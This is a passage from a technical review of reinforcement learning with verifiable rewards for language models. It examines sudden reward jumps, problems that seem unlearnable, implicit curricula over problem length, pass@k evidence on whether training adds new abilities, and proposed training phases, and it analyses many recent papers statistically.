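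| Update rule in the toy model | From 0.1% to 10% | From 10% to 90% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 1,000 | 27 | 38 |
| Divided by the true standard deviation | 58 | 11 | 5 |
| Divided by the standard deviation within groups of 16 | 260 | 11 | 23 |

The toy model weakens one of the tests for a genuine transition, because it shows that the log-odds can bend upward under amplification alone. In the earlier backtracking example, steady amplification made the log-odds rise in a straight line, so an upward bend would have suggested something new. In the toy model, the log-odds are θ, and under the plain gradient θ rises 90 times as fast at a success rate of 10% as at 0.1%, even though the model only amplifies an answer it already gives.

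### From single problems to the average

A problem's starting success rate determines when its reward jumps. Under the plain gradient, problems that start at 1%, 0.2% and 0.1% reach 10% after about 95, 500 and 1,000 units. A training set with a wide range of starting rates will have jumps scattered across the run.

When problems jump at different times, their average reward rises smoothly. Suppose 1,000 problems reach 10% at times spread evenly over 1,000 units. In any 27 units, about 27 problems climb from 10% to 90%, raising the average by about 2 percentage points. If all 1,000 reached 10% at the same moment, the average would rise by 80 points in 27 units.

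The average reward therefore jumps visibly only if the jumps on individual problems happen at about the same time, for example because the problems have similar starting rates or many of them share a skill. A milder acceleration, like the one near step 680 in Open-Reasoner-Zero, also requires jumps to coincide.

An average can also hide problems that the model stops being able to solve. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over the same problems and tested it on separate test sets with 256 samples per problem. Early in training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number that had previously been solvable. The share of training problems that it solved in at least 7 of 8 rollouts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%,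 so it had little left to learn from a growing share of them.

### Do the hardest problems stay flat?

In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) tracked the hardest problems in a training set separately. The Qwen3-1.7B base model tried each of 2,000 competition problems 64 times and failed 147 of them every time. They then trained the model on all 2,000 with GRPO for 1,200 steps and periodically gave it eight tries at each of the 147. The share it solved at least once rose from about 2% to 24% by steps 300–400 and then leveled off. At step 1,200, the model still failed more than 75% of the 147 on all eight tries.

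The untrained model solved 2% of the problems that Zhu and Han call unsolvable on a fresh set of tries, so some of its success rates were above zero. 64 failures can't establish that a problem is unsolvable, because a model with a 1% success rate on it has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row.

Without hints, the untrained model solved 2.2% of the problems within eight tries. It solved 34.0% when given the first quarter of a solution by DeepSeek-V3.2, a stronger model, and 85.4% when given the whole solution. The model could often use the right reasoning when it saw some of it, but it rarely found that reasoning by itself.

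#### Flat despite correct answers

The reward on a problem can also stay flat even when the model sometimes solves it. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) examined hard problems, which they defined as those with an initial success rate below 10%. They labeled a problem unlearnable if the model got it right at least once during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end. To reduce noise, they trained each model three times and kept only problems that received the same label in every run. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, 30.2% of the hard problems were unlearnable and 25.6% were learnable. On another 23.5%, the model never produced a correct answer in at least one of the runs.

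The researchers tested whether these problems simply had too few successes. They put exactly one correct answer in each group of eight, reusing earlier correct answers when necessary. This slowed progress on the learnable problems, and the model still didn't learn the unlearnable ones. Loosening the clipping limit or dropping the KL penalty didn't help either.

The problem may have been the correct answers themselves, because GPT-5-mini rated their reasoning as worse than that in correct answers to learnable problems. In one example, the model was asked for the volume of a region. It calculated the area of an unrelated square, multiplied it by an unjustified factor of 1/8, and got the correct answer, 32. In the toy model, reinforcing one success makes the next more likely because all successes are alike, but reinforcing a lucky mistake may not have that effect.

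With longer training, the reward on some unlearnable problems rose sharply, while performance on validation problems dropped. The most likely explanation is that the model had memorized those training problems. A sudden jump on a training problem is therefore weak evidence of a new skill unless accuracy on similar new problems also rises.

#### Slow improvement and unstable labels

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B with five seeds and found that average reward on the unlearnable problems did rise, by 4.2 percentage points per 100 steps, compared with 11.2 for learnable problems and 38.0 for easy ones. These rates are approximate because a problem dropped out of the average whenever all its rollouts got the same reward, so the set of problems being averaged kept changing. The team also used a much shorter token limit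 than the original experiment did.

The label was unstable. The original rule excluded any problem that earned no reward in even one of the five runs, which left 74 of the 292 candidates. Excluding only the problems that earned no reward in all five runs left 228. The model solved 116 of the 218 problems excluded by the original rule at least once in 128 later tries. Repeated labelings also showed limited agreement at the sample sizes that RLVR normally uses. Chakma and colleagues measured agreement as the number of problems that two independent labelings both select, divided by the number that at least one selects. They estimated it at 0.63 with 8 samples per problem, and projected that reaching 0.90 would take 242 samples per problem.

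The two studies selected different problems, which may explain why Chakma and colleagues found slow improvement while Zhu and Han found a long plateau. Chakma and colleagues followed only problems that were answered correctly at least once in every training run, while Zhu and Han used problems that had no correct answers in 64 tries. In the toy model, the reward would climb slowly on the first kind of problem and barely move on the second.

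Zhu and Han's test was also too coarse to detect small gains. If training raised a problem's success rate from 0.1% to 2%, all eight tries would still fail 85% of the time. But a steady gain of 4.2 points per 100 steps would add up to about 50 points by step 1,200, and eight tries would then rarely all fail. Most of Zhu and Han's problems must have improved far more slowly, if they improved at all.

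The number of mixed groups explains only part of the difference between learnable and unlearnable problems. In the runs by Chakma and colleagues, unlearnable problems produced a mixed group in an average of 2.1 steps per run, compared with 3.1 for learnable problems. But 35 of 156 unlearnable problems produced mixed groups at least as often as the average learnable problem and still improved slowly.

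Another possible cause is that little of what the model learns from other problems carries over to these. Chen, He and Zhao compared the parameter changes that correct answers to different problems would produce. The changes for unlearnable problems were less similar to those for the rest of the training set. Chakma and colleagues found that part of this difference arose because unlearnable problems had fewer correct answers to average. When they used equal numbers of correct answers, the ratio of similarity among easy problems to similarity among unlearnable ones fell from 2.3 to 1.5. That comparison left out the hardest problems, which had too few correct answers.

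### What comes before a first success?

If a jump begins with a rare success, the failures before it might contain signs that the jump is close. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs in Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*. They trained the model for ten steps on the same 1,024 hard problems and found the checkpoint where the most problems went from unsolved to solved. They then restarted training from that checkpoint with different random draws.

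Failed answers to problems that the model solved soon afterward had higher token entropy near the beginning. The researchers measured this by dividing the average of e^H over the first fifth of an answer by its average over the whole answer, where H is the token entropy. A ratio above 1 means that the uncertainty is concentrated early. A plausible explanation is that higher entropy at the start leads the model to try more approaches, one of which may work.

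But many of the first successes didn't last. In one set of restarted runs, an average of 120 training problems went from no correct answer to at least one, and 116 went the other way. Chance alone can produce such reversals. A problem with a constant 1% success rate has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 tries, the number used in these runs. Between two tests, it would go from unsolved to solved about a quarter of the time, and from solved to unsolved just as often.

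Zhu and colleagues considered this set better than a second one, partly because it had more first successes (120 against 118). But its net gain was 4 problems, compared with 15 in the second. High entropy at the start of an answer may therefore identify problems the model already solves occasionally, as well as those it is about to learn. To tell these two kinds of problem apart, the researchers would need to estimate each problem's success rate from many more samples before and after the supposed jump.

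They also used the entropy ratio to get a training signal from groups in which every answer failed. Their method penalizes every answer in such a group except the one with the lowest ratio, with larger penalties for higher ratios. Pass@256 was 80.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 70.0% for GRPO, and 53.3% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 46.7%, a difference of three problems and two problems respectively. Results with a Llama model were mixed.

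### How easier problems unlock harder ones

Accuracy on a problem can also rise when the problem itself provides no training signal. Zhu and Han held out 22 problems that the base model had failed 64 times. Ordinary GRPO training on other problems raised average accuracy on these 22 from 0.6% to 23.9%. The toy model can't explain this because it treats each problem in isolation.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how practice on easier problems can help with harder ones. In its task, the model starts from a given state, must apply L operations in the right order, and earns a reward only if the final state is correct. The model can already carry out any single operation almost perfectly, but it has to learn which operation in the prompt comes next.

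The key quantity is the per-step margin Δ, the probability of the correct next state minus that of an unrelated wrong state. Apart from a small chance of a lucky guess, the expected reward J on an L-step problem and the strength of its learning signal are roughly

$$J_L \approx \Delta^L \qquad\qquad \nabla J_L \propto \Delta^L(1-\Delta)$$

With 45 steps, a margin of 0.9 gives a success rate of about 0.9%, and a margin of 0.99 gives 64%. In the earlier ten-step example, the same kind of power law only explained how a chart can exaggerate a change. Here it also determines the strength of the learning signal, so long problems contribute almost nothing until the margin is high. The signal from a 45-step problem is strongest at a margin of 45/46, or about 0.98. At a margin of 0.5, a 5-step problem gives about a trillion times as much signal as a 45-step problem.

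The model therefore learns short problems first, even if every batch mixes all lengths. Problems of every length require finding the next operation, so practice on short problems also raises the margin on long ones. Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum.

#### Plateau and relay

How smoothly the curriculum works depends on the gaps between lengths. Huang and colleagues consider a mixture in which each length is R times the previous one. They call a length visible when its average reward reaches 1% and mastered when it reaches 99%. If R is large, the wait between mastering one length and seeing progress on the next is

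$$T_{\text{plateau}} = \tilde\Theta\!\left(\frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\right) d^{\,C_B-1}$$

If R is moderate, the wait is at most

$$T_{\text{relay}} \le \tilde O\!\left(\frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\right) d^{\,\left(1-\frac{C_B}{C_B+R}\right)C_B-1}$$

Here d is the number of possible states, η is the size of each update, L_max is the greatest length, and C_B is a constant reflecting how strongly the model has learned the single operations. The symbols Θ̃ and Õ hide constant and logarithmic factors. Dividing one result by the other shows that moderate gaps shorten the wait by a factor of at least d to the power C_B²/(C_B + R). For example, if d = 100, C_B = 4 and R = 4, the exponents are 3 and 1, and the wait is 10,000 times shorter, ignoring the hidden factors.

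Once a length becomes visible, the model learns it quickly under both conditions. The time from 1% to 99% is at most about (L_max/η) times the length, which is much shorter than the plateau.

The factor 1 − Δ explains the difference. It is close to zero once the model has mastered the short problems, so they then give very little signal. With a moderate gap, the next length starts to contribute before that happens, and progress continues from one length to the next. With a wide gap, the short problems have almost stopped contributing while the model still can't solve the long ones. The margin keeps rising slowly, but the reward on long problems doesn't noticeably increase until much later.

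Huang and colleagues compare the late jump to grokking, in which a network suddenly starts doing well on new examples long after it has fitted its training data. Language models trained with RLVR have shown similar plateaus, as in the DELTA experiment with programming problems.

#### Tests on multiplication

In a small synthetic version of the task, the model learned 5-step problems when trained only on those, but made almost no progress when trained only on 15-step or only on 45-step problems. When it trained on all three lengths together, learning the shorter problems helped it learn the longer ones. When it trained on only 5-step and 35-step problems, the reward on the 35-step problems stayed near zero throughout.

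The researchers then trained two Qwen models with GRPO to multiply pairs of numbers, rewarding only exact answers. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on numbers of a single length, its accuracy passed 90% within 100 steps for three or four digits but stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps for five digits. The larger Qwen3-4B-Base learned to multiply four-, five- and six-digit numbers separately, and could then multiply some longer numbers.

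They also trained each model on one mixture with narrow gaps and one with wide gaps:

| Model | Digits, narrow gaps | Digits, wide gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3, 6, 9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4, 6, 10 | 4, 10, 18 |

When the gaps between lengths were narrow, accuracy rose on one length after another, and the models made some progress on the longest. When the gaps were wide, accuracy on the next length plateaued for a long time, and accuracy on the longest stayed at zero throughout.

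The smaller model is the better comparison because both of its mixtures include nine-digit numbers. It did better on nine digits with the narrow mixture, even though they made up only a seventh of the problems there, compared with a third in the wide one. For the larger model, the wide mixture also had a much harder top level (18 digits instead of 10), so the result can't separate the effect of the gap from that of difficulty.

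The experiments support the predicted plateau more strongly than the predicted jump. Accuracy on the longest numbers never rose in the wide-gap runs, which could mean either a very long plateau or a permanent failure to learn. The theory gives no threshold for how wide a gap must be to matter in practice. Tripling the length was a moderate gap in the synthetic task, but doubling it from three digits to six was a wide one in multiplication. The researchers also tested with greedy decoding, which can make a gradual change in the model's probabilities appear as a sudden change in accuracy.

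#### What the theory leaves out

The proofs apply to a much simpler system than a language model. It has a single attention layer (the component that picks out relevant parts of the prompt), and its skill at single operations stays fixed. Every step is the same kind of task, and wrong routes almost never lead to the right final state. The analysis uses the exact average update of a basic policy-gradient method instead of a noisy estimate from groups of rollouts, and the results hold as the number of states grows without limit.

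The theory also defines difficulty only as length. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that hard problems may require rarer skills, or planning and search, which practice on easier problems might not provide. The lucky mistakes that Chen, He and Zhao found also depart from the theory, in which a correct final state nearly always means that the model followed the right steps.

Even so, the theory suggests how jumps on different problems could coincide. In this task, all problems of the same length depend on the same margin, so the model starts to solve them at about the same time. In an ordinary mathematics set, problems of similar length need different skills, so the jumps would be more spread out.

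Plotting accuracy on each step, which is the control for all-or-nothing scoring, would also test this explanation in a real run. If step accuracy stayed flat during a plateau and then rose with the reward, the jump would more likely be a genuine transition than the delayed effect of gradual learning.

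## Can training solve problems the base model never solved?

A model that begins to solve a problem after hundreds of training steps without success may have gained a new ability, or it may have turned a very rare success into a common one. Researchers usually try to tell which by using pass@k with a large k: they sample k answers from the base model and count the problem as within its reach if even one is right. By this test, most of the trained models examined gained little or nothing over their base models. The main exception is an experiment with programming puzzles, in which success rose from zero in 128 tries to nearly 100%.

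### Where the base model overtakes the trained one

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with the models they started from on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Most of the mathematics models came from SimpleRL-Zoo and had started from Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. The study also included DAPO's 32-billion-parameter model. The researchers drew 128 or 1,024 samples per problem, depending on the benchmark.

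The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 samples per problem.

Such a crossing occurs when training makes a model more reliable on most problems but unable to solve a few. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time, while the trained model solves 80 of them 60% of the time and the other 20 never. Pass@1 is 5% for the base model and 48% for the trained one. The trained model's pass@k can't exceed 80% at any k, while the base model's first exceeds 80% at k = 32.

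Yue and colleagues also followed one GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, using held-out problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions:

| Checkpoint | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| Step 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| Step 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| Step 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

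Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly changed. Pass@256 fell mostly after that. The training set had only 2,000 problems, so at 128 problems per step the model had gone through it about 29 times by step 450. Long training on such a small set may explain much of the loss. At step 150, the trained model was slightly ahead of the base model on MATH-500 at k = 256, so the base model doesn't always score higher at large k.

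Results for individual problems are similar. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

A model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, and sampling it many times makes this more likely to happen at least once. The researchers therefore read the successful answers to the hardest problems the models solved. On grade-school problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time, they found at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems for the base model and 23 of 25 for the trained one. Lucky guesses therefore explain little of the base model's success on these problems. The researchers also checked answers to AIME problems, but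 only for six or seven problems per model.

#### Could the base model have written the same answers?

Yue and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the base model could already have produced the trained model's reasoning. Their evidence is perplexity, which measures how unexpected a model finds a text of T tokens:

$$\text{PPL} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1}\times\frac{1}{p_2}\times\cdots\times\frac{1}{p_T}\right)^{1/T}$$

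Here p₁ to p_T are the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token, given the problem and the tokens before it. On two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had perplexities under the base model as low as those of the base model's own more typical answers.

Perplexity is a poor test of whether a solution contains a new step, because it averages over all the tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token answer includes one decisive token with a one-in-a-million probability under the base model. The base model would almost never write that token, yet it raises the answer's perplexity by only about 1.4% compared with a token the model was certain of.

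Pass@k can detect improvement, at least when it is large. The curve for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's outputs, stayed well above that of its base model. In a later talk on the paper, Yue and colleagues reported the usual pattern for Magistral Medium, a much stronger model trained with RLVR alone. They also softened the claim, saying that "very few" problems were solvable only after training and limiting the conclusion to current RLVR in the open-source community.

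### Better answers without training

If RLVR mainly makes existing solutions more likely, a different way of sampling might have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by sampling from a power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole answer to a power α and rescales the results to sum to 1. With α = 4, the value they used, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

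Lowering the temperature is similar to sampling from the power distribution, but it works on one token at a time, which can favor the wrong opening. Suppose one opening leads to a single solution with a probability of 40%, and another leads to three solutions with probabilities of 20% each. Sampling from the power distribution with an exponent of 4 produces the first opening 84% of the time. Sampling at the matching temperature of 1/4 produces it only 16% of the time, because it uses each opening's total probability, 40% or 60%, regardless of how that total is divided among solutions.

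Computing the power distribution exactly would require the probability of every possible answer. Karan and Du approximate it instead. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The software picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and replaces the old version x with the new version x′ with probability

$$A = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(x')^{\alpha}\, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^{\alpha}\, q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

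where q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ from x. The software repeats this ten times before the model writes the next block. It never checks whether an answer is correct. The table compares the results with GRPO on MATH-500 and on HumanEval, the 164 programming problems that OpenAI used to test Codex:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval |
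|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 49.8% | 32.9% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 70.6% | 62.2% |
| After GRPO on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 74.0% | 56.1% |

On MATH-500, power sampling achieved about 87% of GRPO's gain for both models, but it generated about nine times as many tokens per answer. Low temperature alone achieved 67% of the gain for the first model and 54% for the second, so much of training's apparent benefit came from comparing it with needlessly random sampling.

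Power sampling also preserved the range of problems the base model could solve. On MATH-500, its pass@k was higher than GRPO's for every k greater than 1 and matched the base model's at the largest k. The experiment shows that sharpening what the base model already does is enough for most of the single-sample gain on these benchmarks, where the base model solves nearly every problem given enough tries. It can't establish that training does nothing beyond sharpening.

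### A puzzle family with no successes

Evidence for the opposite view has to come from problems that the base model fails. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites ProRL, a project that trained a model with reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. It reports that ProRL expanded what the model could do on two-dimensional letter puzzles, where the base model performed poorly. The paper also notes that such evidence tends to come from large, mixed training sets, which makes it hard to isolate the cause.

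Prolonged runs also need intervention. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a follow-up to ProRL, describes a sharp drop on programming problems when the researchers simply extended their first run. In other cases, improvement stalled while the KL divergence from the reference model rose sharply. The researchers responded by replacing the reference model and clearing the optimizer's record of earlier updates. After a reset, the KL penalty no longer keeps the model close to its starting point, so the model can move further away than it could in a short run.

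Sun and colleagues built a more controlled test called DELTA, which consists of families of programming problems generated from templates. One set of families adapts Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which robots carry strips of colored tape through a factory. The researchers invented a text language for describing the factories, so no model could have seen programs in it during pretraining. The working parts of a factory are pullers, which remove the color at the front of the tape and route the robot according to that color, and painters, which add a color at the end. In the HAS family, the program must accept every tape that contains a given sequence, such as blue-red-red-red, and reject all others.

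The starting model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an instruction-tuned model, so this wasn't zero-RL. It solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 tries each. Sun and colleagues then trained it on 742 other HAS problems with three different rewards:

| Reward | Fully correct programs |
|---|---|
| 1 for passing every test case, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| The share of test cases passed | Below 0.01%, with the reward leveling off after about 100 steps |
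| The share of test cases passed, then all-or-nothing | Below 1% for about 450 steps after the switch, then nearly 100% |

The trained model solved all the test problems. Guessing and answer format don't easily explain this, because a program has to run and pass every test case. The change of reward doesn't explain the timing of the rise in performance, since it came about 450 steps earlier. All-or-nothing scoring may have made the rise look steeper than the underlying improvement, but it can't explain the final result.

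Sample answers to one problem, from before and after training, suggest that the model learned to carry out an approach it could already describe. Asked to detect blue-red-red-red, the untrained model correctly planned a machine whose states record how much of the sequence has appeared. But its program rejected a tape at the first color that broke the pattern, when it should have kept scanning, and left out the labels that mark each state as a puller. After training, the model's program included the labels and returned to the correct state after a partial match.

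### What does zero out of 128 rule out?

All 12,800 attempts at the 100 test problems failed. When n attempts all fail, the upper end of a 95% interval for the success rate is about 3/n, so the average success rate across these problems could still be as high as about 0.023%.

Each training step used 16 rollouts for each of 48 problems, or 768 rollouts. If the training problems were equally hard and the success rate was at this upper limit, a correct program would appear about once every six steps, or about 80 times in 450 steps. As the only success in its group, each correct program would have an advantage of +3.9, compared with −0.26 for each failure. The pass@128 result therefore doesn't rule out that training amplified successes the starting model already produced.

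The failed all-or-nothing run suggests that the true success rate was lower. While every rollout fails, the reward doesn't change the model, so the run keeps sampling what is essentially the starting model. A run of 500 steps without a success would add 384,000 failures and bring the upper limit on the rate below 1 in 100,000. But the reward curve could also look flat if the run produced a few correct programs that were too isolated to have a lasting effect. Counting the successful rollouts would show whether there were any.

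The warm-up with partial credit provided a training signal that the all-or-nothing reward lacked. A program that passes six of ten test cases earns more than one that passes three, so a group of sampled programs can guide training even if none is fully correct. The published rates don't show that the warm-up made full solutions more common, because the 0.023% upper limit for the original model is above the rate reported for partial-credit training. The better evidence that the warm-up helped is that training with the all-or-nothing reward failed when it started from the original model but succeeded when it started from the warmed-up one.

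Correct programs must have appeared during the 450-step plateau, since the all-or-nothing reward had nothing else to reinforce. Saving them and adding up to three to later groups for the same problem made the jump come earlier. The plateau and jump fit the earlier account, in which rare successes become more common slowly at first. Amplification alone doesn't explain how the model got from the failed run to the point where these successes could become more common.

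Practice on related puzzles could replace partial credit. After training on basic Manufactoria families, the model practiced either matching color patterns or treating the colors as binary numbers and comparing them. The two tasks were about equally hard, but only pattern matching prepared it to master HAS. Both tasks gave it practice with the new language, so knowing the syntax wasn't enough. On PREPEND, a harder family that requires adding colors to the front of the tape, even partial credit produced no full solutions.

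DELTA shows that reinforcement learning can take a model from no measured successes to near-perfect accuracy on new problems of the same type. This doesn't directly contradict Yue and colleagues, who studied models trained mainly on whether a complete answer was right. Mathematics problems seldom have anything like test cases, which can reward a partly correct solution.

A jump also doesn't show that the model could solve none of the problems before training. In a DELTA task about simulating bouncing objects, the starting model could solve some of the easiest problems, and training success still jumped to about 70% near step 200. The trained model could then solve 60–70% of problems that combined skills it had practiced separately, but almost none that required a different kind of solution, such as finding a perfectly periodic path.

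### Problems gained and lost

A falling pass@k can hide new successes, as in the 20-pass run that Chen and colleagues describe in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. Of 976 held-out problems, the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had failed 265 in all 256 samples. After two passes through the training set, the model solved 70 of the 265 at least once. After 20 passes, only 38 were solvable, while 152 of the 711 that the base model could solve had been lost:

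| Correct answers out of 256 when the problem was solvable | Problems gained after 20 passes | Problems lost after 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 38 | 152 |
| At least 2 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 32 |

Some of these changes are sampling noise. If a problem's success rate stays the same and c correct answers turn up in two sets of 256 samples, the chance that all of them fall in the second set is

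$$P(c) = \binom{256}{c} \Big/ \binom{512}{c}$$

This probability is 50% for one correct answer, 25% for two and 3% for five. The losses are much better supported than the gains, since 32 of the lost problems had at least five correct answers before training, while only 3 of the gained problems had that many afterward. With hundreds of problems in the test, a few such gains could still be due to chance.

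Some of the gains may also be due to chance. In the table, 61 of the lost problems are ones the base model solved exactly once in 256 tries. Many other problems were probably about as hard for it but happened to get no correct answers, so the unchanged base model would also "gain" problems if it had another 256 tries. Drawing that second set would show how many of the 38 gains, or of the earlier 70, came from training.

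#### Why training can lower pass@k

Chen and colleagues argue that standard RLVR tends to lower pass@k at large k even if the model gains new abilities. For a problem with success rate p, a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

The derivative of pass@256 with respect to p, the chance that one rollout succeeds, is 256 at p = 0 but only about 4 × 10⁻¹³ at p = 1/8. Improving on a problem that the model already solves in one of eight rollouts therefore barely raises pass@256. Training still updates the model on such problems, which concentrates probability on a few favored solutions and can make rare solutions to other problems disappear. On the two benchmarks where this was clearest, training from the fifth pass to the twentieth raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

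To test this explanation, the researchers trained only on problems whose eight rollouts had all failed. They gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group average, so the update could make those answers less likely. This training raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks, whereas training only on problems with more successes could lower pass@256.

The result supports the claim that RLVR's usual choice of problems causes part of the decline, but it is weaker evidence that training creates new abilities. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail eight attempts in a row 66% of the time, so many of the training problems were already solvable. Penalizing common wrong answers may also raise pass@256 just by making the model's attempts more varied. But a loss of variety doesn't fully explain the decline. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained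 model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

### What pass@k can establish

A correct answer with sound reasoning shows that a model can solve a problem. Repeated failure only limits how often it does so, and the limit is looser than it may seem:

| Failures in a row on one problem | Highest success rate at the 95% level | Chance of a success in a group of 16 at that rate |
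|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2.3% | 31% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 17% |
| 1,024 | 0.3% | 5% |

A problem that a model fails 128 times could thus provide a training signal in nearly a third of its groups. Pooling problems gives a tighter limit, but only on their average success rate. For example, the 0.023% limit for HAS allows one test problem to have a success rate of 2.3% if the other 99 have a rate of zero.

No value of k separates the problems a model can solve from those it can't. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough samples, even choosing tokens at random would produce a correct solution. They regard 128 to 1,024 samples as a realistic number, and by that standard DELTA's model learned to solve new problems. If its true starting success rate was 0.02%, training made success about 5,000 times as common, which matters in practice even if training only made solutions the model could already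 produce more likely.

Comparisons at a fixed budget are also biased when researchers use the same samples to choose the unsolved problems and to measure the base model. The base model's score on those problems is then zero by construction, so any success by the trained model looks like a gain. Choosing the problems with one set of samples and testing both models on a fresh set would remove this bias.

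## Does a training run pass through successive phases?

The stage of a run that researchers examine may affect whether training seems to add new solutions or only to make old ones more reliable. Several papers divide a run into two phases, and one of them proposes that this division explains the "aha moment". Their accounts of each phase differ, and few give the step at which the second phase begins.

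### Execution first, planning later

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model first becomes reliable at carrying out steps, such as arithmetic and substitution, and then widens its range of strategies. To test this, they had to separate planning tokens from execution tokens, which they did in three stages:

1. They extracted phrases of three to five words from a large set of correct solutions.
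2. They grouped phrases with similar meanings, using a model that represents text as numbers.
3. They kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions.

A token counts as planning if it is part of one of these phrases, such as "let's try a different angle", and as execution otherwise. The published list is broader than this procedure suggests and includes single words such as "but", "so" and "now", which can join two lines of arithmetic as easily as introduce a new plan. Removing a random 30% of the phrases hardly changed the results, but that doesn't show whether they depend on the most common words.

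In the first phase, the perplexity and entropy of execution tokens dropped sharply and then leveled off. For planning, Wang and colleagues measured what they call semantic entropy, which is calculated from how often the model used each phrase. It rises when a model spreads its use over more phrases. In the Qwen text models, it climbed during training along with answer length and accuracy. They interpret "aha moments" as the discovery and reinforcement of a new strategy.

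The paper covers eight models, two of which also process images. The phases overlap, and the paper doesn't give a training step for the boundary between them. At most three of the models went through the full sequence. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a distilled Llama model and the two image models, planning phrases became more varied almost from the start. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B became more confident in execution, but its planning never became more varied, and its performance stagnated and then declined.

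The models' errors don't fit the proposed order well either. GPT-4o sorted failed answers by cause, and planning errors fell more than other errors in every model. In Qwen2.5-7B, the other errors didn't fall at all, although a phase of mastering execution should have reduced them. The researchers suggest that flawed plans kept better execution from producing correct answers. But lower perplexity shows only that the model became more certain of its steps, not that they were right. The researchers also raised the token limit from 16,000 to 32,000 when more than 20% of answers reached it, so some of the later growth in length may have come from the new limit.

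The paper's modified algorithm, HICRA, gives planning tokens a bonus of 20% of the size of the advantage:

$$A^{\text{HICRA}} = A + 0.2\,|A|$$

Here A is the reward minus the group average. If 2 of 8 rollouts are correct, planning tokens get +0.90 instead of +0.75 in correct answers and −0.20 instead of −0.25 in wrong ones. The table shows accuracy after ordinary GRPO and after HICRA:

| Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Minerva |
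|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.5%, 73.1% | 60.0%, 65.1% | 96.2%, 97.2% | 50.0%, 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.9%, 31.0% | 23.8%, 27.6% | 83.0%, 89.0% | 38.9%, 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 16.3%, 18.8% | 11.4%, 14.8% | 77.6%, 80.2% | 36.8%, 38.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.9%, 8.3% | 0.5%, 0.8% | 53.0%, 54.8% | 27.2%, 25.8% |

The Qwen models gained on all four tests, while the Llama results were mixed. On Qwen2.5-7B, HICRA did no better than Open-Reasoner-Zero on five of the paper's six tests. The gains suggest that planning phrases deserve extra weight, but they provide little evidence about phases because HICRA applied that weight throughout training. A better test would be to apply it only early or only late. If planning becomes the bottleneck later in training, applying it late should help more.

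### Likely answers first, better ones later

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, propose that training first narrows what a model can do and later expands it. Their argument rests on how an update changes a model's score for each possible action, where a higher score means a higher probability. If the advantage is the reward minus the average reward r̄, their result reduces, apart from a constant factor, to

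$$\Delta z_v = \eta\,\pi(v)\,\bigl(r(v)-\bar r\bigr)$$

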